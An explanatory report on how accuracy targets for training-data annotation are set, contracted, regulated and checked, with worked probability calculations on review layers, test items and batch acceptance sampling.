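# Quality control in training-data annotation: how demands for near-perfect labels shape annotators' work and the data

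## How labels are ordered, made and checked

Data annotation is the work of labelling images, text, sound or other data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A program that detects pedestrians, for example, learns from thousands of street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Its developers keep some of the labelled images out of training and use them to test the program, counting how often its output matches the human labels. A wrong label in the training images can therefore teach the program something false, and a wrong label in the test images can make a correct output count as a mistake.

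Many buyers of labels demand that 95 or 99 percent be correct, sometimes more. Firms that sell labels respond by paying some people to check others' work. Whether this produces better data depends a good deal on things the percentage doesn't specify, such as who decides what "correct" means and how many labels the checkers review.

### Three annotation jobs

Drawing boxes is the simplest of the common annotation jobs. An annotator, a person who labels data for pay, opens a street image, draws a rectangle around each pedestrian and picks attributes for each one from a menu, such as whether a parked car hides part of the body. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), and most of them worked on images or video for the self-driving car industry. Unusual cases are harder to label, such as a person sitting on a motorbike, who may or may not count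 as a pedestrian. The written instructions, called the guideline, are supposed to settle these cases.

To label data for a chatbot, an annotator may read two answers to the same question and record which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 such comparisons collected by the chip maker NVIDIA. Annotators chose one of six grades, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no option for a tie, or marked both answers as invalid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Developers use comparisons like these to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Two careful people can prefer different answers, and they have no object to check, as they would in an image, to settle the disagreement.

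At the expensive end, a specialist writes a worked solution and a scheme for grading other solutions. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed China's bar examination wrote a reference answer to each legal question and then a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The average rubric has 19 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI model's answer either meets a criterion or does not. Misleading or unsafe advice loses points. Each question went through three rounds, each with a different expert, at $44.10 to $73.50 per expert.

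### Who orders, who labels, who checks

The requester is the company, laboratory or researcher that wants the labels. It rarely finds the annotators itself. NVIDIA, for instance, relied on two vendors: Scale AI for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated for languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions made the comparisons.

Requesters mainly get labels through annotation companies or platforms. An annotation company employs annotators, usually in offices and on a salary, and sells finished labels to the requester, whom it calls the client. A platform, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, is an online service that gives tasks to independent contractors. The engineers and managers who spoke to Wang and colleagues about buying labels said they weighed price against quality. They described platforms as cheap and good enough for some jobs,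 and said companies cost more but also recruit, train and supervise annotators. Some services combine features of both. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, ran one in which the client could choose between Amazon's own employees and a list of outside vendors.

A reviewer checks annotators' labels and may change them or send them back. Companies call this role QC (quality control) or QA (quality assurance). *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an Indian company where senior annotators held this role on each project team.

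### The path of one batch

When a car maker orders boxes on 10,000 street images, suppliers split the order into batches. Annotators label and reviewers check each batch as a unit. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend working in batches because it gives the project fixed points at which to stop, measure quality and change the instructions.

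Before any batch goes out, somebody has to write the guideline and test it on a few people, or annotators may read the same question differently. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 12 members of Google Health teams. On one project, half of the medical experts read a question one way and half the other, leaving at least half of the dataset useless. These were qualified clinicians, so better annotators would not have solved the problem. The teams came to rely on small pilots, in which trusted annotators find ambiguities before the large order starts.

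The supplier also learns from a pilot what the work will cost. In AWS's manual, *Use Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Plus to Label Data*, the pilot comes first, followed by the price, the contract and then production.

Training comes next. Freeman's interviewees tested new annotators to make sure they followed the guideline rather than clinical habit. In the Indian companies, training for a new project usually took a few days, but managers sometimes skipped it when a deadline was close. Annotators who joined late learned by sitting next to a colleague.

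The annotators then label the data. Increasingly, a model first proposes boxes, known as pre-labels, which the annotators accept or correct. With pre-labels, an image that used to take five minutes now takes one, according to *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026), a news report on the annotation trade in the Chinese province of Jiangsu.

A reviewer looks at the finished work and returns the faulty labels to the annotator for correction. This is rework, and it often comes on top of the day's normal quota. Once the batch passes, the client gets its turn. Under the AWS procedure the client opened a sample of the labels and could comment on each item but could not alter it. AWS required a written comment with every rejected item, which then went to a quality-control team. Finally the client had to accept or reject the whole batch, a decision that AWS's *Accept or Reject Batches* describes as final.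 Rejection sent the batch back for rework and another review. (The same page gives 30 June 2026 as the date on which Amazon would end the service.)

It is hard to say how many real projects look like this. Klie and colleagues reviewed 298 publications that introduced text datasets made with human annotators. Only 22 percent mentioned a pilot, 18 percent training, and 41 percent a separate step to validate the labels. Some teams surely did these things and left them out of the paper. But the sample came from leading conferences and from datasets popular enough for volunteers to catalogue, so the average dataset may well have been made with less care. Commercial orders seldom come with a public paper.

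### Ways of checking

Inspection is the most direct way to check labels. A reviewer compares all or some of a batch's labels with the guideline and marks each one right or wrong. Every label reviewed adds to the cost, and the accuracy of the verdicts depends on how well the reviewer understands the guideline.

Test items, or gold questions, are tasks for which experts have already fixed the answer. The requester or supplier mixes them into the ordinary work and counts how many each annotator gets right. An annotator who scores poorly may be retrained or removed from the project, or someone else may redo the batch. Klie and colleagues found test items in only 9 percent of the publications. Test items suit boxes and simple categories better than chatbot comparisons, where a sensible annotator may prefer the answer that the experts did not.

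A requester can also pay several annotators to label the same item separately and combine the results, which AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* calls annotation consolidation. The majority label usually wins. NVIDIA instead collected three to five opinions on each comparison, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA credit this partly to the removal of outliers and disputed items, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the annotators agreed before cleaning. High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators can share a misunderstanding.

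Automatic scripts catch errors that a computer can detect without understanding the picture, such as an image with no boxes or a box with an empty attribute. They miss errors that leave the file complete and correctly formatted. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that the labelling software sometimes shifted boxes out of place just before it crashed. The script did not detect the displaced boxes, so a reviewer who knew about the crashes had to find them.

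Last, the client may check a sample of the labels. In the AWS service, the two sides agreed on the sample size in their first consultation, and the client then judged the entire batch from that small sample. This takes the client little time, but a small sample can easily contain none of the batch's errors.

### What the percentage counts

An accuracy rate is the share of checked labels that agree with a reviewer's verdict or a reference answer. Its meaning depends largely on what is counted in the denominator.

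Say that each street image carries 40 attributes, and that annotators get each attribute right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

If each image has 40 attributes and errors are independent, a supplier can truthfully report that 99 percent of attributes are correct, while a client who counts images will find an error in about a third of them. For 99 percent of images to be entirely correct, annotators would have to get each attribute right about 99.975 percent of the time, or make about one error per 4,000 attributes.

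The 67 percent figure assumes that errors are independent, but the share of clean images also depends on how the errors are distributed. At the same accuracy rate, 1,000 such images would have 40,000 attributes and 400 errors. If no two errors fall in the same image, 400 images have a fault and only 60 percent are clean. If all 400 errors are in ten images that somebody labelled with the wrong settings, 99 percent are clean. Mistakes tend to cluster because an annotator who misreads a rule breaks it repeatedly, so the true share of clean images is probably often higher than 67 percent.

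If nobody drew a box around a pedestrian, a reviewer who counts only the boxes on the screen will leave that person out of the calculation, and the accuracy rate will stay at 99 percent. The rate also depends on when it is measured. Wang and colleagues' interviewees put accuracy at around 98 percent just before delivery, after several rounds of checking and correction, so we don't know from this figure how accurate the first attempts were.

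The same arithmetic applies to expert work. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of finance and law questions with rubrics, reports that independent experts agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. At that rate, if objections were independent of one another, only about 30 percent of rubrics with 19 criteria, the average length in *LexRubric*, would draw no objections.

### From tagging to expert judgement

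母 met an annotator in Xuzhou who still draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans, for a few hundredths to a little over a tenth of a yuan per box. The head of another firm in the city estimated that automatic labelling can replace about 85 percent of the human work in mature fields such as driving. That figure is one executive's guess, but falling orders at neighbouring firms are consistent with it. Demand has shifted to people with professional training, and monthly pay in the trade now ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan.

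American companies are hiring for similar work. Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year. They use detailed rubrics to grade AI systems on jobs such as drafting a legal brief or a financial memo. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature that Josh Dzieza wrote for The Verge, follows one of these contractors onto a project where hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. According to the feature, a computer can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging such work.

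Models can also write rubrics, at far lower cost, but so far expert rubrics seem worth the extra money. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a benchmark on which expert criteria made an automatic judge about 27 percent more accurate than model-written criteria did. Researchers still buy cheap judgements too. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison, accepted only workers with a past approval rate of at least 95 percent, and took the majority vote of three. The lowest fee that one *LexRubric* expert received for one question would pay for 4,410 of those comparisons.

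Expert work is also harder to check. A reviewer can spot a crooked box in a second, but it takes another lawyer to notice that a rubric omits a legal exception. Chen and colleagues added a mechanical test to their experts' reviews. They had a large, a medium and a small model answer every question, and treated a rubric as suspect if it clearly ranked the models in the wrong order or failed to separate good answers from bad. Experts approved the repairs, and the team dropped questions that still did not separate good answers from bad. Of 872 annotated questions, 649 remained. The test also flags a sound rubric whenever the small model happens to give the better answer.

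### Where the evidence comes from

It takes several kinds of evidence to show whether strict accuracy targets produce reliable data. Contracts, laboratory papers, standards and laws record what buyers demand in writing. Mathematics shows how much a score or a sample can reveal about unchecked labels. Fieldwork inside annotation companies examines how checking affects an annotator's day and who prevails when annotator and reviewer disagree, while surveys, workers' own accounts and press investigations cover people who work online. Controlled experiments test whether review, clearer instructions, better pay or test items change the labels. Audits of finished datasets count the errors that got past every check, and training experiments measure how much those errors harm a model.

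## Written requirements: contracts, laboratory papers, standards and laws

Contracts, laboratory papers, standards and laws are good evidence of what somebody demanded or promised, but they can't show whether anyone carried out the checks or how many labels were right.

### Accuracy as a sales promise

Annotation companies compete partly on accuracy, and many advertise a figure. YPAI's *Enterprise-Grade Data Labeling* guarantees 98 percent accuracy on fixed-price projects. NextWealth's *The True Cost of Model Rework* promises 99 percent in the service-level agreement, the part of a contract that sets measurable standards for the work. One vendor on AWS's online marketplace promises at least 96.5 percent. HabileData's *Data Annotation Services* instead advertises inter-annotator agreement (IAA) of at least 95 percent, but calls it "IAA Accuracy," which confuses agreement between annotators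 with accuracy.

NextWealth uses its figure to argue for paying more per label. In its hypothetical project, a client buys 100,000 labels at $0.15 each, of which 85 to 90 percent are correct, or the same number at $0.35 each, of which 99 percent are correct. After repairs and retraining, the project with cheaper labels costs $121,500 and the other costs $68,000. The difference is a factor of 1.8, although the headline claims a factor of three. More importantly, NextWealth never defines an error, so a client can't tell whether the 99 percent refers to whole tasks or to parts of a task. In the street-image example, that choice made the difference between 99 percent and 67 percent.

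A headline rate also averages over easy and hard cases, as Digital Divide Data's *What 99.5% Data Annotation Accuracy Actually Means in Production* points out. The company, itself an annotation supplier, imagines a dataset with 99.8 percent accuracy on common categories and 85 percent on rare ones. If the rare categories make up 2 percent of the labels, the overall rate is

0.98 × 99.8 + 0.02 × 85 ≈ 99.5

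Any supplier can meet a 99.5 percent target and still get about one in seven of the rare cases wrong. In street images, those may be wheelchair users and cyclists at night. Digital Divide Data, which sells annotation checking, recommends that a contract set a separate error measure and a minimum share of labels to check for each category, name the reference answers, and state agreement thresholds for tasks that need judgement.

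Aya Data, another supplier, tells buyers to expect around 95 percent on simple tasks and more on specialised ones such as medical imaging. The higher target makes sense if targets should rise with the stakes, but competent people often disagree about specialised labels. Freeman's clinicians split evenly over how to read one question, and a higher percentage in the contract would not have helped them decide which reading was right.

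When labels fall short, the supplier usually has to redo them. The vendor on AWS's marketplace offers no money back under its "refund policy", but promises to rework the project free of charge until it reaches the benchmark. Second Talent, in a marketing blog for buyers, says that one or two free rounds of revision are the norm, and describes credits to the client of 5 to 10 percent for each day of delay. A supplier bound by both terms has to redo the labels free of charge and still meet the deadline. NextWealth also mentions penalties for errors, without giving their size. Fieldwork is needed to find out which terms clients enforce, and how they and the managers settle on a target.

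### A contract without a percentage

Clients and suppliers rarely publish their contracts, but the British government's procurement marketplace hosts a template from Appen, a large supplier that uses independent contractors. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) contains no accuracy rate. Clients may still have one, but they have to negotiate it in the statement of work, the separate order that describes each job.

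The client has five business days to examine a delivery and request revisions in writing, with reasons. If it sends no such notice, or puts the labels to productive use, it has accepted them. A delivery of 10,000 street images with 40 attributes each has 400,000 attributes to check. One person spending five seconds on each would check only about 29,000 in five eight-hour days.

Appen also guarantees for 90 days that its work meets "generally accepted industry standards", which the contract doesn't name. If the work falls short, Appen redoes it, and refunds the fee only if it can't. The client may not withhold any amount due. Appen disclaims every implied warranty of accuracy and doesn't promise error-free work. These commitments are far weaker than those in other companies' advertisements. A buyer who wants 99 percent accuracy would have to get that figure, the way it is calculated and the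 remedy for missing it written into the statement of work.

The people who do the labelling appear in the template as "Contributors", who work for posted rewards. Appen takes responsibility for paying them. The clause on redoing faulty work protects the client's money and leaves open whether a contributor earns anything for the second attempt. (Platforms have their own rules on rejection and pay.)

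### What AI laboratories disclose

AI laboratories are among the largest buyers of labels, and in 2022 two of them described their annotators in some detail. The better-known account is the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of five companies' published documents, summarises how the researchers chose annotators. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The InstructGPT paper reports a soft cutoff of about 75 percent agreement on both tests.

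Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who passed the screening test agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A second group, hired from the same sources without the test, agreed 77 percent of the time. The comparison gives no sign that the test made annotators more consistent, though it was not an experiment on screening, and other differences between the groups may explain the gap. Both figures would fall well short of HabileData's 95 percent. But these labels are preferences, so the disagreement doesn't mean that a quarter of them are errors.

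Anthropic instead selected workers for output, recruiting American workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "master" qualification and keeping the most prolific. In a passage that Chalkidis quotes, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had not used agreement rates, or any other direct check on the labels, to screen workers. They later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time. The researchers did discard comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference. They had mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which leaves a reviewer little basis for calling a choice wrong.

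Both accounts are now dated, and the laboratories have not replaced them with anything as detailed. Chalkidis reviewed documents up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, and found that OpenAI had published nothing further about hiring or preparing annotators since InstructGPT. Anthropic stated for Claude 3 and 4 that it works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers, and it listed the kinds of tasks the workers do. Google mentioned the diversity of annotators on certain projects and its own best practices in its first Gemini report. These passages contain no screening score, agreement rate or accuracy target.

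One reason may be that laboratories increasingly train models on feedback from other models. But they still buy human judgements, and Chalkidis worries that they are obscuring the labour behind their products. Teams that release a dataset for others to use tend to disclose more than laboratories that keep their data private, because they have to persuade strangers to trust their labels. NVIDIA's researchers published their rule for discarding disputed comparisons in 2025, and the *LexRubric* team published its fees in 2026.

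### "Free of errors" in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometric identification and some uses in the courts. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train and test such a system must suit its purpose, adequately represent the cases it will handle, and be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The article lists annotation and labelling among the operations that developers must manage. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law) in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* confirms that the duty extends to the labels.

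The article requires datasets to be free of errors only as far as possible, so it sets no fixed threshold, although "free of errors" sounds stricter than any vendor's promise. It defines neither an error nor the effort that counts as the best possible. The Commission's summary, printed above the legal text, omits the qualifier. The summary isn't binding, but a company that relied on it could end up demanding 100 percent accuracy from its suppliers, which the law doesn't require.

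No developer has to comply yet. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but amendments now in force have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as biometrics, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under EU safety legislation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the date at 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

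Much of the labelling described so far falls outside Article 10. The Act leaves motor vehicles to their own safety legislation, so the article does not directly govern boxes drawn on street images for self-driving cars. It covers chatbot comparisons only if the chatbot is, or becomes part of, a high-risk system.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Davenport (2025), convenor of the group writing the draft European standard, outlined it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. In June 2025 the draft had a chapter on annotation methods, with sections on removing bias and on "poisoned" (deliberately corrupted) annotations. The outline contains no accuracy rate, and Davenport was still asking for suggestions and papers.

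ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures of data quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling. Part 3 leaves the detailed methods and metrics to each organisation, so two firms could both follow it even if one set an accuracy target of 90 percent and the other 99.9 percent. A buyer would therefore learn more from a certificate about the supplier's procedures than about its labels.

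### Spot checks and void batches in China

China's rules on labelling already apply. Article 8 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires developers to write "clear, specific, and feasible" labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and verify their accuracy with spot checks, but it sets no accuracy percentage. The end of the article, in a translation on CYRILLA, also requires developers to train and supervise the people who do the labelling.

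A Chinese national standard on annotation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It divides the work among labellers, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements and supervisors who check samples of everyone's work. Nobody may both label and review within the same task. Annotators must pass an exam before they start, and take another periodically or when the rules change substantially. For every correction, the supplier must record both versions of the label, who made each one and when.

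The standard sets different rules for functional and safety labels. Functional labels teach a model to perform a task, such as describing a city to a tourist. Somebody must check a sample from every batch by hand, and inaccurate content has to be labelled again. If the sample contains illegal or harmful content, the whole batch is void. Safety labels teach a model how to respond to dangerous requests, and at least one reviewer has to approve each of them. If more than 5 percent of a batch fail the safety check, the whole batch is void, including the labels that passed.

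This rule counts only safety failures, so it is not a 95 percent target for overall accuracy. The standard sets no maximum error rate for functional labels. A companion standard on generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is stricter. In its English translation, it requires the data in a batch to be labelled again if a sample contains inaccurate functional labels. If 99 percent of the labels in a large batch are correct, a random sample of 100 still has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a supplier who followed the clause literally would redo most batches of that quality.

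Both standards are recommendations, but companies have a reason to follow the companion standard because it also supports the official registration of AI services. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, considers it unclear how far companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models.

### What counts as an error

The documents differ more in who or what decides that a label is wrong than in how strict they are. Under Appen's template, work is faulty if it falls below an industry norm that the contract doesn't describe. InstructGPT's screening used the researchers' own judgement as the reference. The researchers' priorities changed with the job, so annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful answer containing a false claim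 could therefore deserve a high rank in the training data and a low rank in the evaluation.

Under European law, how errors in a dataset are judged depends on the system's purpose. A box that is ten pixels too wide may be accurate enough for counting people in a crowd but useless for measuring a tumour. This is sensible, but it means nobody can judge a label without knowing what the client will build, and annotators often don't know. The same dataset may also meet the legal requirements for one product but not for another.

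The Chinese annotation standard comes closest to a list of faults. An answer is defective if it has no clear connection to the question, treats an unanswerable question as answerable, contains typing mistakes, rambles, or has a personal style that was not requested. In one worked example, a traveller asks about Beijing, and a reply that recommends Nanjing fails for lack of usefulness. Two reviewers will probably agree about that reply and about a typing mistake, but they may well disagree about whether an answer rambles. When they disagree, an arbitrator decides which label counts as correct.

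### Time for the annotator

Exams, second reviews and relabelling all take time that somebody has to pay for. Only one of these documents directly limits the burden on annotators. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, required companies to set aside "adequate and reasonable time" for each annotation task. It didn't specify how many minutes that meant, so an annotator would have had trouble proving a breach.

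The companion standard of 2025 was developed from that document. It kept the exams, the separate reviewers and the sampling of every batch, but dropped the clause on time. The annotation standard also has no such clause, and no rule on pay for relabelling or for work in a void batch. Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data, not the conditions under which people produce it. Google's first Gemini report refers to the nonprofit Partnership on AI's guidance on the responsible sourcing of data work, but Chalkidis found only broad statements there.

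A supplier facing a stricter target can hire more reviewers and allow more minutes per image, or it can keep the same staff and deadline and have annotators correct their labels after hours. Either approach could satisfy the accuracy terms in these documents, except the 2024 clause that the later standards dropped.

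## The mathematics of checking labels

A supplier who hires more reviewers to meet a stricter target can use probability theory to calculate how many are enough. Similar calculations work for tests, samples and votes, but they all require knowing or assuming how accurate the people involved are. Most of the rates below are plausible assumptions, so the results mainly show which targets a procedure could reach.

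### Layers of review

If annotators get 10 percent of labels wrong, a batch of 10,000 starts with 1,000 errors. Suppose a reviewer then checks every label, corrects 70 percent of the errors and changes 1 percent of the 9,000 correct labels to wrong ones. The reviewer removes 700 errors and adds 90, which leaves 390, or 3.9 percent of the batch.

If e is the error rate before a review and e′ the rate after it, the errors that the reviewer misses amount to 0.3e and the spoiled labels to 0.01(1 − e), so

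e′ = 0.3e + 0.01(1 − e) = 0.01 + 0.29e

Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from 3.9 percent, gives an error rate of 2.1 percent after a second reviewer and 1.6 percent after a third. Each reviewer reads all 10,000 labels, but the first removes a net 610 errors, the second 177 and the third only 51.

The error rate stops falling when reviewers spoil as many labels as they repair. Setting e′ equal to e gives

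e = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.70) ≈ 0.014

The floor of about 1.4 percent depends only on the reviewers, not on the annotators' own error rate. With these reviewers, no number of layers of review will produce the 99 percent accuracy that NextWealth promises. If an annotator is already 99 percent accurate, one pass of review raises the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. To get the floor below 1 percent, reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors would have to spoil fewer than about 7 in every 1,000 correct labels.

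A catch rate of 70 percent may be too high. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collects studies of people who inspect software for faults. The median inspection found 30 percent of the faults, with a range of 8.5 to 92.7 percent. At a 30 percent catch rate, three layers of review would leave 5.5 percent of labels wrong, and the floor would be 3.2 percent. Software differs from labels, though, and controlled experiments with annotators are better evidence.

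Manufacturers face the same diminishing returns when they inspect critical parts repeatedly. The model in *Impact of inspection errors on performance measures of a complete repeat inspection* gives the number of inspections that minimizes the total cost of accepting faulty parts, rejecting good ones and inspecting. An annotation company could make the same calculation, but it would need to know how much a wrong label costs the client.

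### When reviewers share a mistake

The formula assumes that the second reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors that the first one missed. Those are probably the harder ones.

Suppose every annotator and reviewer misreads the rule about people sitting on motorbikes, and that this accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points of error. No reviewer corrects these labels, but each catches seven-eighths of the other errors. The first reviewer still catches 70 percent of all errors and leaves 3.9 percent, as before. The second leaves 3.2 percent instead of 2.1, and the floor is now 3.1 percent. A manager who measured only the first reviewer's performance would see no difference between the two cases.

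Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse a similar problem in chatbot comparisons. An annotator prefers the longer of two answers, though the shorter one is better, and the reviewers who pass or fail the label also favour longer answers. If the reviewers' bias is stronger than their ability to recognise the better answer, a system that counts every pass as independent evidence assigns ever higher confidence to the wrong label.

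Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty, but may not reveal the right answer. Let b be the initial probability that the label is correct and r the probability that the bias is at work. At the point where a wrong label favoured by the bias passes as often as a correct label without it, Yang and colleagues prove that the probability of correctness settles at

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r]

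With b = 0.9 and r = 0.2, this is about 97.3 percent, however many reviews follow.

When another review wouldn't help, the supplier can get a fresh label by asking somebody to compare the two answers from scratch rather than judge the existing choice. This adds information as long as the bias, relative to people's skill, affects labelling and reviewing differently. The practical gain looks modest so far. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, a system that tracked how correctness and bias depend on each other had 4.65 percent lower expected losses than one that tracked them separately. The simulations assumed that the system knew how strong each bias was, which an annotation company rarely would.

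### Scoring annotators with test items

Test items measure the annotator instead of repairing the label. Say that a company gives each annotator 20 of them and requires 19 correct answers. An annotator with accuracy a passes by getting all 20 right or making exactly one mistake:

P(pass) = a²⁰ + 20a¹⁹(1 − a)

If a check samples 20 labels and requires 95 percent accuracy, an annotator can make at most one error and pass. Assuming errors are independent, an annotator who is 96 percent accurate has a 0.442 probability of making no errors and a 0.368 probability of making exactly one, for a 0.810 probability of passing. This annotator fails 19 percent of the time despite exceeding the 95 percent target. An annotator who is only 92 percent accurate passes 52 percent of the time.

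In a workforce with 80 annotators of the first kind and 20 of the second, about 15 of the 80 and about 10 of the 20 would fail. Most of the people who failed would therefore be from the better group, and half of the weaker annotators would keep working.

A score of 18 out of 20 gives only a rough estimate of a person's accuracy. The standard 95 percent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, runs from 68 to 99 percent. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, developed ways to calculate these intervals for online workers and used them to decide whom to remove. According to *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014), a requester who dismisses many good workers gets a bad reputation and finds it harder to attract others.

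Longer tests help only partly. With 200 test items and a pass mark of 190, the 92 percent annotator's chance of passing drops from 52 to 7 percent. The 96 percent annotator still fails 18 percent of the time, because their true accuracy is only one percentage point above the 95 percent pass mark.

Such a test also takes a long time if its items are hidden among ordinary work. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes a system for annotating calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings contains three test items, and an annotator can take at most two batches a day. At that pace, 20 test items take four days and 200 take nearly seven working weeks. Khan's pass marks are 85 percent for transcription and 90 percent for translation and for extracting facts, which Khan calls educated guesses.

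*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels and 200 for 40,000. But the rule comes from research on estimating quantities, such as the price of a product, so it doesn't show how much evidence is needed to dismiss a worker.

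Some platforms update the score after every test item, so early mistakes lower it the most. Appen tells requesters that it removes contributors whose accuracy falls below the minimum "at any point" and replaces their labels with other people's. If a requester set the minimum at 95 percent and applied it from the first question, one mistake in the first 19 would be enough to remove an annotator, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7 percent. An annotator who is 96 percent accurate has a 54 percent chance of making that mistake. A requester can avoid this by applying the minimum only after a reasonable number of answers.

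### Accepting or rejecting a batch

The mathematics of checking a sample comes from arms manufacture. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by NIST, the American standards agency, traces the method's early use to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet by firing it, so it fired some from each lot and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot.

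A simple plan has two numbers: how many items to check and how many faults to allow. Suppose a client checks 100 labels and accepts the batch if no more than two are wrong. If the batch is large and 3 percent of its labels are wrong, the chances of finding zero, one or two errors are

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100(0.03)(0.97⁹⁹) + 4,950(0.03²)(0.97⁹⁸) ≈ 0.048 + 0.147 + 0.225 = 0.420

(There are 4,950 ways to choose two labels out of 100.) The client will accept such a batch 42 percent of the time. If the supplier may resubmit a rejected batch unchanged and the client draws a new sample, the batch has a 66 percent chance of being accepted within two attempts.

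This calculation treats the client's reviewer as infallible. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, give the usual correction. If p is the true error rate, m the share of errors that the reviewer misses and f the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly flags, the error rate that the reviewer appears to find is

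p′ = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

The table applies this to a reviewer who misses 30 percent of errors and flags 1 percent of correct labels.

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect reviewer | Chance of acceptance, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 92% | 76% |
| 2% | 68% | 57% |
| 3% | 42% | 40% |
| 5% | 12% | 17% |

The fallible reviewer more often rejects good batches and accepts the worst batch, and rejects a flawless batch 8 percent of the time.

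Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make the decision fairer. If three such reviewers check each label independently and all three must approve it, they miss 2.7 percent of errors but flag about 3 percent of correct labels. A flawless batch would then fail 57 percent of the time. With a majority rule, they flag almost no correct labels but miss 22 percent of errors. Maisano and colleagues conclude that requiring unanimity is too severe unless reviewers make very few mistakes.

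### How large a sample a 99 percent target needs

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, apply acceptance sampling to labels. They first show that small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rate. If 5 percent of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 gives an estimate with a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. Checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points.

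A client who only needs to accept or reject a batch can check fewer labels, but a strict plan still requires many checks. One such plan for a batch of 1,000 checks 428 labels and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. It rejects a batch with 1 percent errors at most 1 percent of the time, and accepts one with 3 percent errors at most 10 percent of the time. It offers no guarantee for error rates between those two, so a client who needs to tell 98 percent accuracy from 99 would have to check more labels.

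Checking labels one at a time and stopping once the result is clear can save a lot of work. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues tried this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of sentences in which people marked names. Errors appear in 6.4 percent of the sentences. The strict version of the method reached a decision after 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. The saving was smaller and the decisions were inconclusive on a set of film reviews with a 2 percent error rate, which lies in the middle of the range where the plan guarantees nothing.

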